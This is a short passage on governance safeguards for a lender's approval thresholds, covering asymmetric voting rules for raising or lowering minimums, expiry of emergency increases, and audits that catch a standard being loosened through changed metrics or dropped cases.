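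A rule can make thresholds **easier to tighten than to loosen**, because the lender has a financial reason to prefer lower ones. For example, a simple majority might be able to raise the minimum immediately, while lowering it would take two-thirds of the votes and a 90-day wait. The danger is that thresholds will only rise. Each increase sends more applications to senior officers, and a queue of 2,000 people waiting for a decision is also harmful. An emergency increase should expire after six months unless new evidence supports it.

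This safeguard also requires a definition of loosening that covers more than lowering the number. The lender could keep its minimum at 0.80 and still weaken the standard by adopting a more generous metric, dropping difficult applications from the sample or allowing more retries. The auditor should run the old and new procedures on the same archived cases, including any the new procedure would drop. If the new procedure passes explanations that the old one failed, the committee should have to justify those passes under the stricter rules, even if the overall pass rate is the same.
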